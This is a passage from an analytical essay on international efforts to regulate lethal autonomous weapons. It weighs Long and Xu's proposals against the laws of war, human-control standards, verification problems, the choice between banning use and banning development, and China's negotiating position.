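Many critics blame the consensus rule. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on AI, said that it had produced an "empty agreement" against the wishes of the majority. If all 98 states that backed binding rules are parties to the convention, they make up about three quarters of its 128 members, and they could probably have opened negotiations under majority voting.

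But the CCW banned blinding lasers under the same consensus rule. Those lasers were not yet in use, whereas Brazil's delegate told the November conference that autonomous weapons "are already in use". Long and Xu's diagnosis of military temptation explains why some states now want to use their veto.

Long and Zhu's emphasis on definitions explains the lack of a treaty less well. By Løvold's account, delegates fought on the last night over phrases about whether to negotiate and whether the result would be binding, not about what counts as an autonomous weapon. States that wanted a treaty were ready to start negotiating without first settling the definition.

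The talks only partly support the claim that a great power must lead. Russia's resistance shows that a great power can stop a treaty in the CCW, but any other member could too, so it is weak evidence for the claim. The great powers also do not form a bloc. China said it was willing, and the Guardian's sources accused Russia of filibustering but said US delegates were looking for a compromise. Løvold is harsher on the Americans and holds that Russia and the United States both got what they wanted.

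A treaty negotiated outside Geneva would be a better test of Long and Xu's claim. The peace research institute SIPRI notes growing pressure to move the debate to other forums, and Løvold argues that serious states now have no alternative. Without the consensus rule, these states could very likely write a treaty, but they could not make Russia or the United States join it. A treaty without two of the largest military powers would mainly restrain the countries least likely to build the weapons. Supporters might still hope that it would stigmatise the weapons and influence the armies of countries that had not joined. Long and Xu's claim gives little reason for that hope, though the Geneva conference did not test the claim.

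## Which weapons to ban and how to enforce the ban

Long and Xu want states to ban some autonomous weapons before armies deploy them. Their legal argument in the 2020 article has four steps:

1. International humanitarian law applies to attacks with LAWS.
2. Machines cannot yet weigh military gain against harm to civilians, or recognise a real surrender.
3. Humans must therefore decide on lethal attacks.
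4. States should therefore ban, in advance, weapons that exclude all human control.

States accepted the first step when they adopted the 2019 guiding principles. The second step is a claim about technology that holds better for some rules of war than for others.

### The rules of war

The rule of distinction supports the argument wherever soldiers and civilians mix. In the 2019 review, Zhu and Long add that an enemy can trick the neural networks that recognise images. These networks often fail in counterintuitive ways, so a commander may not foresee the mistake.

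Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Zhu and Long also report an exception for space and the deep sea, where there are hardly any civilians to harm, so an autonomous weapon could obey the rule without much judgement. A drone over a city therefore supports Long and Xu's argument better than one that hunts submarines in mid-ocean.

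Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. What is feasible depends on the surroundings and the weapons available, but one part of the rule is firmer. Under Additional Protocol I of 1977, which binds China, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. They cannot do that with a weapon that has no means of recall. This is probably the best legal reason to ban such weapons, and it applies however sophisticated they are. It isn't conclusive, since artillery shells can't be recalled either. But a shell lands within a minute or two, while a loitering munition may search for hours, and civilians may move close to the target in that time.

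Zhu and Long write that the rule protecting people who are out of the fight is easy to apply to prisoners but harder to apply to surrendering or wounded fighters. This problem doesn't arise for a defence system that fires only at incoming missiles, so the rule is mainly a reason to be strict about weapons aimed at people.

Scharre doubts that public conscience, the moral sense of ordinary people, can do much for arms control, and calls it a "fragile reed". In Zhu and Long's summary, his reasons are that the concept is absent from international law, has no fixed standard and is hard to measure. The first reason is wrong as stated, because the Martens clause in Additional Protocol I mentions "the dictates of public conscience". The other two are stronger. Løvold cites a 2026 survey in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons, but the survey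 came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, and people who agree on "control" may disagree about what to ban.

Zhu and Long also discuss the rule against unnecessary suffering, but it gives little basis for banning autonomous weapons. The rule concerns the injury a weapon causes, as with exploding bullets or blinding lasers, and a bullet wounds in the same way whether a soldier or a program decided to fire it. Supporters of a new protocol can copy the form of the ban on blinding lasers, but they need a different justification.

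Long and Xu's argument relies on what machines cannot yet do, so it gets weaker as machines improve. AI has advanced a great deal since 2020, and anyone who repeats the argument now needs to recheck its second step. Zhu and Long were already less certain in 2019, when they pointed to AI's victories at Go, poker and quizzes and left open whether AI could one day follow the laws of war.

Their review also contains a different argument for human control, which they credit to Scharre. The laws of war bind people, not machines, so people must keep making life-and-death decisions if those laws are to keep governing war. Better technology does not weaken this argument, because a court could not punish even a program that judged proportionality perfectly. But the law already binds the officer who launches an autonomous weapon, so the argument shows only that a human must answer for the launch, not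 that a human must approve each target.

### How much control is enough

There is a gap between Long and Xu's third and fourth steps. A weapon that picks its own targets while an operator watches would break the rule that humans must decide on lethal attacks. But their ban covers only weapons that exclude all human control, so this weapon would stay legal. States would need a second rule that sets a minimum level of human control for such weapons.

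States agree on the phrase "human control" more than on its meaning. Wareham's (2018) *Report on Activities*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, records that virtually every state that spoke at the GGE's April 2018 meeting stressed the need for human control.

Scharre makes it more precise by separating three jobs that a human can do: operating the weapon, acting as a fail-safe who stops it when something goes wrong, and making the moral judgement. He expects operating to matter less as machines improve, and the other two jobs to matter more. His ideal is a "centaur", a team in which the machine contributes precision and the human contributes flexible judgement. Garry Kasparov developed a similar kind of chess after losing to the computer Deep Blue.

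According to Zhu and Long, Scharre allows two exceptions: human supervision alone in a saturation attack, and full autonomy when the enemy cuts communications. Long and Xu could accept the first, but the second would allow something close to the weapon they want to ban.

Supervision may also give humans very little control in practice. In *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) argue that control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system chooses targets, know enough about the situation, and can question the system's output. Studies of air defence systems found that operators did not meet these conditions and often had only a short time to veto a target. Bode and colleagues worry that armies are making this weak control normal through everyday use, without any public decision to accept it.

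A better minimum would add limits that don't depend on someone watching a screen. CISS describes recommendations that SIPRI and the Red Cross published in June 2020, soon after Long and Xu's article. The recommendations suggest limiting the weapon's parameters and where armies may use it, and supervising it suitably. For instance, an army could program a munition to attack only radars, and only over open sea, and those limits would still work if the enemy jammed the radio link.

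Mako finds China's own formula, "always under human control", closer to supervision than to human approval of every target.

### The proposals and what became of them

Long and Xu mainly propose a new CCW protocol that would ban only fully autonomous weapons. China proposed roughly the same ban in 2022, though with its narrower definition. In October 2026, by Løvold's count, 163 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for the CCW to start negotiating an instrument, and five voted against. Three weeks later the CCW agreed to draft one by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding.

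They also want stricter rules for weapons aimed at people than for weapons aimed at objects. Edwards reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has gone further and called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, "whether by design or in practice". The words "in practice" matter because an army could describe a weapon as anti-vehicle and send it after cars full of people. Such a ban is also one of Scharre's four options.

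Another proposal is to improve national legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires states to check whether a new weapon would break the law. Lawyers can examine a rifle's design once, but a weapon that learns may behave differently a year later, so they would have to test it in many situations and repeat the tests when its software changed. Mako complains that China reveals very little about its reviews and finds other major powers similarly reticent, so progress is hard to see from outside. In a working paper for the CCW, China (2025) encouraged all countries to "enhance their control capacities", which leaves the job to each government.

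Long and Xu want responsibility to follow the chain of command, so that officers answer for autonomous weapons as they do for other weapons. The 2019 guiding principles already referred to a responsible chain of human command. In their review, Zhu and Long explain that responsibility matters to victims because a trial lets them or their families see the offender punished and may deter further crimes. Responsibility is hard to assign when a commander followed the instructions and could not have foreseen what the weapon did. Punishing that commander seems unfair, but punishing nobody would encourage the casual killing that Scharre fears. Stricter weapons reviews would help by giving commanders a clearer idea of what a weapon might do.

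The article also proposes a UN centre for AI. The closest equivalent so far is a scientific panel that the General Assembly created in 2025, but its mandate excludes military uses.

Finally, Long and Xu suggest starting with autonomous nuclear weapons. This is sensible, since few countries have nuclear weapons and none of them gains from a launch that its leaders did not order. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty, and there is no evidence that the article influenced them, but it is the closest that two great powers have come to any of these proposals.

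### Whether inspectors could find the weapons

Long and Xu illustrate the problem of verification with a face-recognition algorithm, which can search a crowd for a missing child or for a person to kill. An inspector who finds the algorithm on a military computer learns almost nothing about how it will be used. It becomes part of an autonomous weapon when engineers connect it to something that can kill and let it act without a human, which they could do with a software update after the inspectors have left.

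The article proposes making verification binding, so that a state could not refuse it. This would let inspectors in, but it would not help them recognise a banned weapon. To rule out a hidden autonomous mode, they would have to read all the weapon's software and then make sure the army did not replace it before a war. Few armies would show a rival that code, because it might reveal how to deceive the weapon.

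Binding verification would be more useful after an attack had killed someone. Investigators would then have a narrower question to answer, whether a person approved that attack, and they might find the answer in the weapon's own records.

A case from Libya shows how much they would need those records. Bode and colleagues recount that in 2021 a UN panel suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters without direct human control. The manufacturer's chief executive replied that the drone cannot select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button". Outsiders have struggled to establish who is right. A treaty requiring armies to keep such records and hand them over might have settled the matter.

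So the remedy works much better for investigating deaths than for detecting hidden weapons. Investigations are still useful, since the rule on command responsibility would mean little without them. But a government wants to know what weapons its rival has in storage before it decides whether to disarm, and these investigations begin only after people have died.

### Banning use or banning development

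The 2020 article describes two different bans. One would prohibit the development, deployment and use of LAWS. The other, which the article advises China to support, would prohibit only their use and leave the underlying technology free. The two are partly compatible, because a country can give up a weapon and still study face recognition. They conflict over the weapons themselves, because a ban on use alone would let an army build, test and stockpile them.

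A ban on use is easier to verify than a ban on development, because use leaves wreckage and witnesses, whereas development can take place on an ordinary computer. A ban on use also suits the CCW, whose full title refers to restrictions "on the Use" of certain weapons. Its protocol on blinding lasers forbids armies to use the lasers or transfer them to others, and does not mention development.

The history of chemical weapons is less encouraging. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war but let states keep them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. States kept large stockpiles until after 1993, when they agreed on a treaty that also banned possession. An army that stored autonomous weapons could likewise use them on the first day of a war, and would face the most pressure to do so if it was losing.

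China had already chosen the narrower ban. On 13 April 2018, its delegation told the GGE that it wanted to negotiate a protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Wareham reports that when campaigners asked for details, the delegation said it did not support a ban on development or production. The campaign still added China to its list of countries calling for a ban, which then had 26 names. Long and Xu's advice to China follows this official position, but their broader passage goes well beyond it.

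Kania was suspicious of the announcement. On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. China had supported a binding protocol in 2016 but left that support out of its 2018 position paper, issued only days before the delegation called for a ban. Kania describes this as strategic ambiguity, through which China could sound sympathetic to a ban while remaining free to build the weapons. The ambiguity might also put pressure on the United States and other democracies, which are more sensitive to public opinion. Kania connects this to the Chinese military's idea of "legal warfare", using law to restrict an opponent while avoiding restrictions on oneself.

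Strictly speaking, the contest did not contradict the announcement, because China had offered to give up only the use of such weapons. That answers a charge of lying, but it also supports Kania's point that the offer required little of China. China was also cautious later. Mako notes that it abstained in November 2025, when 156 states backed a resolution calling for the GGE to complete its work. None of this proves that China was insincere, since a government that feared these weapons but distrusted its rivals might have behaved the same way.

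### Preparing for failure

Long and Xu are more open about their own strategy. They advise China to take part in arms control and also to prepare for its failure by advancing military AI. The armed forces were already inclined to pursue military AI. In an April 2020 report, which came out at about the same time as the article, Kania described Chinese weapons whose makers already advertised them as autonomous or "intelligentized", though the weapons' sophistication was hard to judge.

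The obvious defence of this advice is that no state will disarm alone. If the talks fail, a country that had stopped its research would be at a disadvantage against one that had continued. Zhu and Long report a similar view from Scharre, that expecting countries to keep AI out of their armed forces is as naive as expecting them to do without electricity.

But every other country can say the same. American or Russian officials who read the article could treat it as a reason to speed up their own programmes, which would make the failure more likely.

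The defence also justifies less than it seems to, because China can improve its reconnaissance, logistics and missile defences without building a weapon that nobody can stop. It could even promise never to use such a weapon, without waiting for a treaty. Because the Chinese military prefers central control, China would give up little by making that promise, and its calls for a ban would be easier to believe.
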